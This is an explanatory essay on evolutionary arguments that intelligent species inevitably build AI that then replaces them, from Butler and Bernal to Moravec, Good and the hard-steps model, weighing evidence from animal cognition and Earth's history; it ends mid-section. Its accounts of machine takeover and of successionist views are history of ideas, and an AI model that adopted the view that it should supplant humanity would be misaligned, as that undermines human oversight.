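# Does intelligence naturally lead to artificial intelligence? Evolutionary arguments and the evidence for and against them

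## What the claim says and where it came from

People who claim that intelligence naturally leads to artificial intelligence (AI) think that evolution tends to produce intelligent species, that these species sooner or later build machines that can think, and that the machines first help their makers and then replace them. AI here means machines that match or exceed people across the whole range of intellectual work. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a version of the claim in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Physicists, roboticists, inventors and astronomers have restated it since.

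Two groups use the claim today, for different purposes. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) want to know what sort of being might have sent a signal, so they need the claim to hold for intelligent species in general. People who ask about the Earth's future don't need to know how often intelligence evolves, because it has already evolved here. Much of the confusion about the claim comes from mixing up these two uses.

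### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Evolution tends to produce high intelligence (the evolution step).
2. Intelligent species go on to build AI (the building step).
3. AI makes up for the weaknesses of its makers' bodies and minds (the assistance step).
4. AI takes over from its makers (the replacement step).

The evolution step relies on natural selection. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents, so the successful variants become common without anyone choosing them. In 1860 Darwin's friend Asa Gray explained the process in The Atlantic by comparing it to boatbuilding. People fit a new rudder here and a new rig there, keep the boats that serve them best and let the others rot, until a single primitive boat has given rise to scows, skiffs and sloops. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter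 in a history of self-reproducing machines, describes this as perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the evolution of technology. Gray had to add the condition "if boats could engender", because boats have no offspring and people copy them for a purpose.

Boats change through cultural evolution, in which people pass on ideas, techniques and institutions by teaching and imitation, altering them along the way, and some spread while others die out. This requires no genetic change, so it can happen much faster than biological evolution. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that on Earth it is already overtaking natural selection. The building step is a claim about cultural evolution, so evidence about brains and genes cannot establish it, because a planet might produce many intelligent species that never develop technology.

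Whether the evolution step holds depends largely on the balance between convergent evolution and contingency. Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. Birds, bats and insects each evolved flight, and octopuses have eyes built much like ours. If high intelligence resembles flight in this respect, other planets with life probably have it too. Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on accidents that could have gone otherwise. If the asteroid that hit the Earth 66 million years ago had missed, the large land animals might still be dinosaurs, and primates might never have evolved high intelligence.

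Our own existence shows that intelligence can evolve, but we can learn very little from it about how probable that is. Anyone who asks how common intelligence is must be on a planet where it evolved. We would find ourselves on such a planet whether one living world in ten produces intelligence or one in a trillion. This bias, which arises because observers can only evolve in some places, is called an observation selection effect.

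Another term relevant to the whole chain is teleology, which means explaining a process by an end it is supposed to move towards. It is reasonable to explain a kettle on the stove this way, because somebody put it there to make tea, but nobody directs natural selection towards a goal. A common suspicion about the claim is that people who call AI "the next stage of evolution" tacitly assume that somebody does.

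### Versions and strengths

The core of the argument is the strongest form of the building step, that an intelligent species that survives long enough will build artificial intelligence. This is the inevitability claim, and it doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The assistance version adds that AI makes up for its makers' weaknesses and serves them, while in the replacement version AI takes over from them.

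"Takes over" could mean that the makers die out, that they live on under the machines' control, or that they gradually turn themselves into machines. Dick's term, "postbiological universe", is milder than it sounds. He defines it as a universe in which most intelligent life has moved beyond flesh and blood, so many biological species could still be alive and running their own affairs.

The claim also comes in different strengths. Calling AI a possible outcome of intelligence means only that nothing in nature forbids it. Calling it likely means that the odds are above even. Calling it inevitable is a much stronger claim, and it depends heavily on the condition that a civilisation "survives long enough". If a civilisation has a 1% chance of building AI in each century, and that chance never falls, the probability that it has done so is 63% after 100 centuries and above 99% after 500. That reasoning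 is sound under its assumptions, but it fails if the chance per century can fall to zero, for example because a society forbids such machines and the prohibition holds. It also ignores the possibility that the civilisation destroys itself first. If the chance of that is also 1% per century, the odds that it builds AI first are only about even.

Whether the outcome is desirable is a separate question, since a person can think AI is inevitable and dreadful, or wonderful and unlikely. But writers on this subject often let their preferences affect their forecasts. The physicist J. D. Bernal opened *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) by warning that there is a future of desire and a future of fate, and that human reason has never learnt to separate them.

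### Why the chain is weaker than its links

The conclusion is less plausible than the four steps taken individually, because it requires all of them to hold. If each step has a probability of 80%, which is generous for some of them, the probability that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. Someone who is fairly confident in each step should then think the whole story is more likely false than true. Even at 95% for each step, the product is 81%, which leaves about one chance in five that at least one step fails. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the actual probabilities.

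Each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The 80% for the replacement step is the chance that AI takes over given that intelligence evolved, the species built AI, and AI proved helpful. A reader who instead enters an overall guess that AI will one day rule some planet counts the doubt about whether intelligence evolves there twice, because the guess already includes it.

The order of the steps can also mislead, because replacement does not require assistance. A machine could push its makers aside without ever having been much use to them. If that is right, the assistance step drops out of the calculation, and with 80% for each of the other three the result rises to 51%. On Earth, the evolution step has already happened, so its figure is 100%.

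The calculation has the same form as the Drake equation, which SETI researchers use to estimate the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by the fraction of those stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each system, the fractions of these on which life, then intelligence, then technology appear, and the average lifetime of a technological civilisation. Dick points out that the lifetime largely determines the answer and that we know almost nothing about it. The equation has no separate factor for AI, and the building step comes after its factor for technology.

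Even if the combined probability of all the steps is small for any one planet, the total number of cases can still be large. If every step occurred on only one life-bearing planet in a million, a galaxy with ten billion such planets would still contain ten thousand cases. But evidence that this happens somewhere gives little support to the much stronger claim that it happens to any species like ours.

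### From Butler to Lovelock

Butler's letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He began by observing that machinery had advanced enormously in a short time, from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants had changed slowly. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for organisms, so that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would be to machines what intellect has been to us. He concluded that humanity is making its own successors and that their supremacy is only "a question of time". People would live on much as horses and dogs do now, and the machines would treat them well because they would need people to feed, repair and breed them.

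Butler ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. He asserted the building and replacement steps, thought the outcome inevitable, and seemed appalled by it. He didn't discuss whether evolution in general favours intelligence, though he set out the mineral, vegetable, animal and mechanical kingdoms as a single series. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this. The letter includes a joke about a fertile union between two steam engines, and *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that commentators still disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

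Butler's version of the claim also changed. In a second letter, in 1865, he treated machines as extra limbs that had made humanity more capable, which is close to the assistance version. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that the limbs had become parasites. He argued that people spend endless labour on making machines breed better because they believe it is in their interest, and that the human body may waste away as machines take over its work. George Eliot described a similar decline in 1879 and added that the machines that outlast us might do everything we do without being conscious of anything, a possibility Butler had not dwelt on.

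Bernal started from the body's weaknesses. A civilised worker's limbs, he complained, use nine-tenths of the energy in his food and need exercise to stay healthy. He proposed keeping the brain and discarding most of the rest of the body. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life, a person would move into a short rigid cylinder, with the brain in circulating fluid and its nerves wired to telescopes, microphones, manipulators and whatever else the work required. Later, brains would link into compound minds, and synthetic parts would replace the brain cells themselves.

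This scheme does not fit neatly under either version of the claim. The machinery assists its user and eventually replaces almost all of the original person, but no separate AI ever takes charge. Bernal nevertheless called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". A critical note on the book, *new man*, calls this balderdash, arguing that ordinary people could control the same flexible mechanisms from outside. Bernal had anticipated this objection and answered that human physiology must eventually become the limiting factor, but he gave no argument that it would. Anyone who accepts the assistance step but doubts the replacement step can raise the same objection, because a tool can make up for a person's weakness without replacing the person.

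Bernal was also more careful about probability than most of his successors. He gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He noted that evolution does not usually move every creature from one way of living to another, and that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He expected humanity to split in a similar way. Perhaps a tenth of the population, the scientists and those who thought like them, would transform themselves and move into space. The rest would stay on Earth, which would become a human zoo so well run that its inhabitants never noticed.

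Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway had more to say about other planets than these writers did. In a passage from *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) that Dick quotes, they wrote that any biological society which sets out to develop highly intelligent automata must resign itself to complete domination by them. The only escape they saw was to keep the machines well below their makers in intellect and to destroy them or wipe their memories at regular intervals. This is nearly the strongest form of the replacement step, and it applies to any society, anywhere, that tries to develop such machines. They don't claim there that every intelligent society will try, but they had no doubt that such machines could be built. Arthur C. Clarke, in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), quotes their assertion that a general-purpose digital computer can think in every sense of the word, so long as somebody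 first defines the word explicitly, a condition Clarke called "the joker".

The best-known modern statement of the replacement version is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec foresaw a "postbiological" world in which cultural change has swept away the human race and its artificial offspring have taken its place. He compared this takeover to a much older one, in which RNA or DNA may have replaced a simpler replicating system such as clay. According to a summary of the book listed by the Social Science Research Council, he expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, by 2028. Unlike Butler, who wanted war, Moravec wanted people to take pride in their descendants. Present-day successionists, who hold that AI should or may rightly succeed humanity, have carried this attitude further.

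The clay comparison shows that an analogy can settle little here. Prokopenko and Budden, in *Is humanity just a phase in a robotic evolution?* (2015), start from the same hypothesis about clay crystals and ask whether humanity is a similar stepping stone for robots. They conclude in favor of the assistance version, in which people and AI co-evolve and technology augments human intelligence. Their main reason is that software improves faster than robot bodies can, and that a mind spread across a network could not simply move into a robot. That may be a reason to doubt that a robot species will emerge, but it is much less reassuring about a system that stays in the network.

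In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined building, assistance and replacement into one smooth path, and treated technological evolution as an outgrowth of biological evolution. In Dick's summary of the book, people willingly have their brains scanned and carry on as software, without a hostile takeover. The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 review, *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, reports that Kurzweil called the construction of artificial humans inevitable, and quotes his reason that stopping computer technology would require repealing economic competition. He also described the road as paved with gold. Butler had given the same reason in *Erewhon*, that people build better machines because it pays, but he wrote of it with dread. Because this reason concerns market economies on Earth, it is difficult to base a law about intelligent species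 on it.

Yet many later statements of the claim generalise from our civilisation to all others in this way. An essay in Time, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, argues that since *Homo sapiens* surpassed *Homo erectus*, something will surpass us, probably made of silicon, and that life on older planets must have reached that stage long ago. A SETI Institute page about a 2015 symposium states that "we are engineering our successors" and then draws consequences for SETI by assuming that something similar happens in other technological societies. That assumption is the inevitability claim itself, and it rests on one civilisation, ours, which has not finished the process. Dick at least offers a general principle, that any society able to improve its intelligence will do so.

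Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, goes furthest, describing a universal evolutionary route from carbon chemistry through intelligent life to AI. Miletić also concedes that nobody can say with certainty whether intelligence is a convergent feature of evolution, and that an alien culture might reject a postbiological future for religious or philosophical reasons. Both the evolution of intelligence and the building of AI are therefore uncertain, so "universal" is too strong a word for the route.

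James Lovelock, the chemist behind the Gaia hypothesis, accepted the later steps without the first. In *Novacene* (2019) he argued that humans are probably the only intelligent species the cosmos has produced so far, which would be unlikely if evolution tended strongly towards intelligence. He still expected electronic beings, descended from our AI systems and able to improve themselves, to succeed us as the leading intelligence on Earth. Like Butler, he thought dependence would prevent conflict. The new beings would need a cool planet as much as we do, and so would have reason to preserve the organic life that helps keep it cool.

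### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, whom people often group with these writers, became famous for a different argument. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of the singularity to this paper.

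The argument is that if someone builds such a machine, an explosion follows. Because this is a conditional, its strength does not depend on whether any civilisation ever builds one. Alan Turing had reasoned similarly in 1951, in a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control.

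Good opened the paper by saying that humans need to build the machine early to survive. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, a forecast that the website SuperintelligenceRecord lists as a failure. Both claims are about humans at a particular time, not about what intelligent species do in general.

Good also saw the danger. Clarke quotes his remark that to build such a machine is to play with fire, and that fire once helped us keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that when the machine arrives, we may be the other animals. Good's argument bears most directly on this step from assistance to replacement. If he was right, the time between a machine that helps its makers and a machine they cannot keep up with might be short. Anyone who accepts the argument should probably raise their estimate for the replacement step, but has no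 reason to change their estimate for the building step.

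## Whether evolution tends to produce technological intelligence

We know evolution can produce a species that builds radio telescopes, because it has done so once. Whether it tends to do so is much harder to establish, and biologists and astronomers have argued about it since the 1960s, partly because "intelligence" can mean a crow's skill with a hooked twig or a civilisation's ability to smelt iron. There is fairly good evidence that evolution readily produces the first kind of intelligence, but little evidence about the second, because only one species has ever smelted iron.

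### Clever animals in separate lineages

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who wrote *Life's Solution* (2003), is the best-known defender of convergence. He thinks life has a limited number of workable designs, so separate lineages keep arriving at the same ones regardless of accidents along the way. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver rejects that conclusion in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) but repeats some of the examples, such as the sabre-toothed hunters that arose separately among marsupial and placental mammals.

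Intelligence seems to have evolved repeatedly, up to a point. In *Children of time* (2023), the palaeontologist Giovanni Mussini counts at least eight lineages that separately became social, good at solving problems and able to use tools: the apes, the Old World monkeys, the New World monkeys, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots, and the cephalopod group that contains octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. New Caledonian crows make probes from twigs and leaves to fish for food, and regional differences in the designs suggest that the birds have improved on an older model. Goffin's cockatoos make separate tools for wedging, piercing and extracting, and use them in sequence. One species of octopus assembles a portable shelter and carries it for later use.

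Birds are a useful case because their brains look very different from ours. The mammalian neocortex has layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clumps of neurons with no obvious landmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), anatomists a century ago took this to mean that much of what birds do is reflex. Harvey Karten began to overturn that view in the 1960s by mapping the brain circuits of pigeons, owls and chickens and comparing them with those of mammals. He thought both groups had inherited the circuits from a common ancestor, but Luis Puelles, who studied embryos, thought the circuits had evolved separately.

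Several papers published in *Science* in 2025 bear on this disagreement. They examine the pallium, the region of the vertebrate brain most involved in cognition, which includes the neocortex in mammals. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) argues that birds and mammals evolved similar sensory circuits separately (amniotes are the reptiles, birds and mammals). For these papers, researchers compared gene activity in individual cells and traced how the circuits form in embryos. Ikerbasque's press release on the work, *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, reports that most of the excitatory neurons, which pass information across the pallium, evolved in new and different ways in each group. A few cell types, such as those of the deep cortical layers, appear to be ancient and shared.

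Specialists disagree on what this settles. One told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, another thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better, and Fernando García-Moreno, who worked on the studies, said both were right. *Mammals and birds took different paths* (2025), a blog post on the papers, lists another study from the same set that found similarities between the bird and mammal pallium.

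On either reading, birds and mammals evolved their complex brains from a simpler one. Their last common ancestor lived about 310 million years ago and already had a head, a small brain and the genes for making both. So the bird evidence shows that evolution can produce intelligence from a simple vertebrate brain more than once, which is a weaker claim than that it would produce intelligence from scratch. Octopuses are better evidence for the stronger claim because, as Mussini notes, their last common ancestor with vertebrates plausibly had no brain.

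### Simpson, Mayr and Gould

The biologist George Gaylord Simpson made the classic case for contingency in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" (1964). According to Lineweaver, Simpson held that every species is a quirky product of its own history, and that we should not expect to find humanoids elsewhere. The fossil record supports him on one point, since no extinct species has ever evolved a second time.

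Carl Sagan replied that SETI needs only what he called the functional equivalent of humans, meaning any creature, humanoid or not, that can build and operate a radio telescope. There may be many evolutionary routes to such a creature, and even if each is unlikely, their combined chance could be substantial. For example, a thousand independent routes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. But nobody knows how many routes there are or how likely any of them is.

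Sagan also claimed that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied that only the chordates, and doubtfully the cephalopods, had evolved intelligence among more than 28 phyla of animals. Among thousands of subdivisions of the chordates, only one small group of primates had evolved it to a high degree, and bacteria, fungi and plants had not evolved it at all. Sagan objected that bacteria are our ancestors and so did evolve intelligence. Lineweaver pointed out that Mayr meant the lineages that stayed bacteria, which have not become any smarter in about three billion years.

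Mayr's count refutes the idea that intelligence is useful to every organism. A bacterium, for example, has no use for a brain and could not supply one with enough energy. The count is much weaker evidence against the idea that some lineage will become intelligent once many kinds of animals exist. It also depends on the threshold Mayr chose. Only one species qualifies if the threshold is building radio telescopes, but Mussini's eight lineages, most of which are not primates, qualify if it is making and using tools.

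Stephen Jay Gould argued for the contingency of evolution by imagining the tape of life replayed a million times. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again, in a passage from *Wonderful Life* (1989) quoted in Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man*. That is hard to dispute as a claim about our species, but Sagan's creature need not resemble us. Mussini adds that the number of species has recovered after every mass extinction and then kept growing. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs may have determined which animals became intelligent without much changing the chance that some would.

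### The trend in brain size

Frank Drake, who made the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960, thought the fossil record showed that evolution tends to produce technological intelligence. When Lineweaver asked him for his strongest evidence, Drake answered that brains have grown steadily throughout evolution, in all varieties of animals, and that even mass extinctions did not reverse the growth. This argument assumes that there is a niche for human-like intelligence and that other species would evolve to fill it if it were vacant. Lineweaver calls this assumption the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the 1968 film in which apes take up farming and riding once humans have lost the power of speech.

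Drake's evidence came mainly from Harry Jerison, who spent decades measuring the skulls of living and fossil animals. Large animals have large brains whether or not they are intelligent, so Jerison used the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. The average living mammal has an EQ of 1. In Jerison's plot, EQ rises over the past 200 million years.

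Lineweaver's main objection is to how Jerison made the plot. Jerison chose a trait in which humans are extreme and traced it back through our own ancestors, a method that produces a rising line for any extreme trait. Lineweaver drew the same plot for relative nose length, with elephants at the top, and the line rose just as convincingly, though nobody takes this as evidence that evolution favours long noses. When he removed the three other lines that had risen since splitting from ours (birds, dolphins, and the hoofed and carnivorous mammals), only the line leading to humans still rose, and every remaining group that had branched off from it stayed flat. He adds that some lines on Jerison's plot represent a single species and others thousands, which makes the rising lines look more typical than they are.

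This seems right, and it removes most of the support for a general trend, but it doesn't explain the three other risers. Lineweaver argues that they were not really independent. Dolphins and humans shared an ancestor until about 85 million years ago, so they inherited the same genetic switches for adjusting brain size. If thousands of species keep using those switches, a few will end up with big brains. Aliens would not have the switches, so the repeated evolution of big brains on Earth is no evidence about how alien brains would evolve.

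But if evolution on Earth had to assemble those switches once, evolution elsewhere might assemble others that do the same job, and the octopus is some evidence that it can. Lineweaver's stronger point is that the shared history makes the number of independent trials smaller than it looks. He notes that heads evolved only once, and no plant or fungus has come close to growing one. He also admits that existing heads may have prevented later ones from evolving, which would be hard to establish.

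Continents that have been separated for a long time are almost reruns of evolution. Lineweaver argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, we could name creatures that had evolved it on independent continents, and we can't. He makes this argument in a single sentence and does not go through the continents individually.

South America shows what such a comparison might look like. Monkeys reached it from Africa, and the New World and Old World lines split more than 36 million years ago. Mussini reports that both lines started with modest brains, with an EQ of about 1 after correcting for kinship between species, and that both later produced species above 3. Capuchins now use stone tools, as some African apes do, but no animal that evolved in South America has built a fire. The ancestors of guinea pigs and capybaras made the same crossing at about the same time, but the Natural History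 Museum's *Study shows how mammals evolved to have bigger brains* reports that the relationship between their brain and body size did not shift. A new continent can therefore help an already brainy group become brainier without having the same effect on its neighbours.

### Whether clever animals have had enough time

Lineweaver points out that octopuses have been evolving separately from humans for about 600 million years, and that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million, yet neither has built a radio telescope. He suggests that if intelligence led naturally to technology, it should have done so in these animals by now.

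Mussini replies that the octopus figure of 600 million years is the age of the lineage, and that its intelligence evolved later. The nautilus, which probably resembles the earliest cephalopods, has a simple ring of nerve tissue around its gullet. Complicated brains evolved after other cephalopods lost their external shells, which left them exposed to fish but free to live among rocks and reefs. The most elaborate brains, those of shallow-water octopuses, are probably much younger still.

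Mussini finds that high intelligence is similarly recent in nearly every lineage. The first elephant relatives had an EQ of about 0.2, and its sustained growth began around 30 million years ago. Dolphins and their closest relatives evolved large brains 15 to 20 million years ago, and the crow family may be no older than that. Even the brainiest dinosaurs, the troodontids, were about on a level with ostriches and chickens. All eight of Mussini's lineages acquired their mixture of sociality, tools and general intelligence within roughly the last 100 million years, although animals have existed for more than 500 million.

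Mussini explains this by starting from a random walk, in which each lineage's intelligence is as likely to fall as to rise. Intelligence can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so the spread widens and the most intelligent species become more intelligent, even without any general pressure towards intelligence. Gould explained the growth of complexity in much the same way. A random walk alone is too slow to match the fossils, so Mussini adds that the number of species has grown exponentially. If one lineage in 10,000 becomes highly intelligent in a given period, there will probably be none among 1,000 lineages, but about ten on average among 100,000.

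The exponential growth is open to dispute, because some palaeontologists think it only appears in the record because the rocks have been sampled unevenly. Mussini sets it beside a curve that the palaeontologist Dale Russell published in 1983, in which the maximum EQ among animals doubles about every 51 million years. The recent points on Russell's curve include three species of the genus *Homo*, so Lineweaver's objection to selecting our own lineage applies to it too. That objection doesn't apply to the dates of the elephants, parrots and octopuses.

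Recency explains the absence of technology less well in dolphins. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees less than 10 million years ago. Dolphins have had larger brains for their body size than any other living animal except humans for up to twice that long, so a lack of time alone can't be the reason.

### Hard steps

Even if animals tend to become intelligent, planets may very rarely produce animals. The physicist Brandon Carter made an influential argument for a similar conclusion in 1983, and his only biological evidence was the date when intelligence appeared. The Sun will last about 10 billion years in its present form, and intelligent observers appeared on Earth after about 5 billion. Carter found it strange that the two figures were so close, because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifespan of a star.

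Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence usually takes much less time to evolve than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes about as long, the similarity between the time it took on Earth and the Sun's lifetime is a coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, almost all planets run out of time, and the rare ones that produce intelligence mostly do so late. Observers exist only on those rare planets, so they should expect to find that much of their star's lifetime has passed. Carter chose the third possibility and concluded that beings like us are very rare.

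He attributed the long wait to hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions so improbable that the expected waiting time for each exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The model ignores easy steps, which are almost certain to happen quickly. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to describe how cancer arises from a series of unlikely mutations, and that the timing of real cancers supports it.

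The model predicts when unlikely steps should occur. If a step has a tiny and roughly constant chance of happening in each century, and we learn that it happened within the habitable time T, it is equally likely to have happened at any moment in T. If n such steps have to occur in order and all happened within T, their dates are distributed like n moments picked at random from T and sorted from earliest to latest. These dates divide T into n + 1 intervals with the same average length, so the expected date of the k-th step is kT/(n + 1).

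If five steps occur within Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, the average gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.92 billion years. The fifth step is then expected after 4.6 billion years, the age of the Earth, leaving an expected 0.92 billion years before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates and gives most of the dates in the table below. The date for photosynthesis comes from *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023), and the one for animals from Mussini. Times are in billions of years after the Earth formed.

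| Candidate step | Expected date | Earth's record |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.9 | by about 0.9 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 1.8 | about 1.9, possibly earlier |
| Cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) | 2.8 | uncertain, before 3.6 |
| Multicellular animals | 3.7 | about 4.0 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The match looks impressive. Mills and colleagues reject the model's conclusion, but they put the average gap between the candidates at 0.84 billion years and acknowledge that the even spacing has helped keep the model popular.

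The roughly even spacing of the proposed evolutionary steps is weaker evidence for Carter's model than it seems. In the model, the steps fall at random times, so some gaps should be very short and others very long. For five steps, the standard deviation of a single gap is nearly 0.8 billion years. In the actual list it is only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, so the spacing is more even than the model predicts. Some of this evenness may come from how the lists are compiled, since two of the model's developers proposed rough evenness as a test of whether a step belongs. Carter began with one or two steps. Larger numbers became attractive after climate modellers calculated that the biosphere might last only another one to two billion years, and he revisited the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

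We also can't infer from the dates how hard the steps were. If the expected waiting time for each step is ten times T, the chance of completing all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, divided by 120 because they must occur in order, or less than one in ten million. If each waiting time is a thousand times T, the chance is smaller by another factor of ten billion. In both cases, the rare planets that complete all five steps show the same average spacing between them.

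In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall applied Bayesian analysis to the timing of these transitions. This method starts with a range of possible waiting times for each transition, weighted by how plausible each seems beforehand, and reweights them by how well they predict the observed dates. Short waiting times lose weight because they make such late and widely spaced transitions unlikely. Very long ones all predict the dates about equally well, so the evidence doesn't favor one over another. The analysis can therefore support the view that the steps were hard, but its estimate of how rare intelligence is depends heavily on the initial assumptions.

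According to Mussini, the analysis also implies that planets orbiting long-lived red dwarfs would have a high probability of completing the transitions, because the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the n-th power of the time available. For five steps, ten times as long gives 100,000 times the chance, as long as the steps remain hard. Whether such planets suit complex life is uncertain.

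Mussini objects that step models assume each step has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete, while the chance of a technological species has been rising as animals diversified. He doubts that the last stretch, from animals to us, was a hard step. The model offers some support for this doubt. If the change from clever animal to technological species were one of five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, it would have about a 9% chance of happening within 100 million years of the previous step, and about a 1% chance within 10 million years. On Earth, clever animals appeared within the last 100 million years, and our lineage took less than 10 million years to go from something like a chimpanzee to us.

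But a quick transition isn't necessarily likely. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* includes "try-once steps", which a planet either passes when the occasion arises or never passes. These steps take no time, so we can't detect them from the dates of past transitions. If our ancestors passed such a step by luck, we can't infer from how quickly they succeeded how likely success was.

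### Oxygen in place of luck

Carter began his argument by rejecting the idea that intelligence evolves easily but late, because he could think of no reason for the delay. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can suggest several possible reasons. For most of its history the Earth was unfit for creatures like us, and it became fit as life and the planet changed each other. On their account, each evolutionary step needed little luck once the environment allowed it.

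Oxygen is their main example. The early atmosphere had almost none. Oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through the Earth's history, and settled near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. Cells with a nucleus probably needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of the modern amount, and animals around 0.1% to 1%, while people need more than 50%. The Earth has therefore been reliably fit for human bodies for only about the last 9% of its history, so we should not be surprised that we appeared late.

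Mills and colleagues must then explain why each of the five candidates seems to have happened only once. Biologists usually consider a trait easy to evolve if it has evolved many times, as the image-forming eye has (perhaps 40 times), and hard if it has evolved only once. Mills and colleagues suggest ways that an easy trait could still look unique. One possibility is that other lineages evolved it too, but died out and left no trace. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis with structures that descend from bacteria their ancestors swallowed more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that bacteria had been turned into such structures only once. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out in the remote past, we would almost certainly have missed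 them.

Alternatively, the first species to acquire a trait may have kept others from evolving it. Once one group of bacteria was good at releasing oxygen by photosynthesis, species just starting to evolve that ability could not compete. A successful group can also destroy the conditions it arose in. Photosynthetic life did this when it filled the air with oxygen, which would have ruined the chemistry that probably started life. Humans may be another example. Biologists still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction, and if it did, we eliminated the closest thing to a second technological species.

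The proposal is strongest for the later steps and weaker for the earlier ones. Oxygen can't explain when life began, or when the photosynthesis that produced the oxygen evolved. Mills and colleagues suggest that the early seas were too hot for photosynthesis, perhaps above 70°C, but they acknowledge that many climate modellers think those seas were mild. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether there was enough oxygen for animals only just before animals appeared or hundreds of millions of years earlier. Nor does oxygen explain why clever animals appeared only in the last 100 million years or so, since the air has been good enough for humans for 400 million years. Mussini rejects such environmental windows as an explanation for the recent burst of intelligence, because parrots, elephants and octopuses became clever under quite different conditions. The two accounts fit together reasonably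 well if oxygen set the earliest possible date for large animals, and the slow accumulation of species explains the further delay before intelligence.

A more serious objection is that the environmental changes may themselves have been lucky. Mills and colleagues argue that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once the right photosynthesis existed, but they allow that geological hard steps could take the place of biological ones. Scherf and Lammer (2025), in *How Common Are Biological ETIs in the Galaxy*, consider planets with plate tectonics and suitable amounts of oxygen and carbon dioxide to be so rare that our nearest technological neighbours may be 33,000 light years away. If so, Carter's conclusion still holds, but the improbable steps are geological and atmospheric rather than evolutionary.

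Mills and colleagues describe observations that could distinguish their model from the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have refuted. Biologists could establish whether the supposedly unique steps were unique, and geologists could determine when the Earth first had the conditions each step required. Astronomers could test the models more directly by analyzing the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, most of these planets should show no sign of life. If photosynthesis is a hard step, many should have atmospheres like the early Earth's, with signs of life but no oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common, and more common on older planets.

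### Fire, water and hands

A species can be intelligent but have no way to make a machine. Astronomers Balbi and Frank argue that advanced technology depends on metalworking, which depends on fire. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and early metalworkers reached the temperatures they needed by burning wood or charcoal in air.

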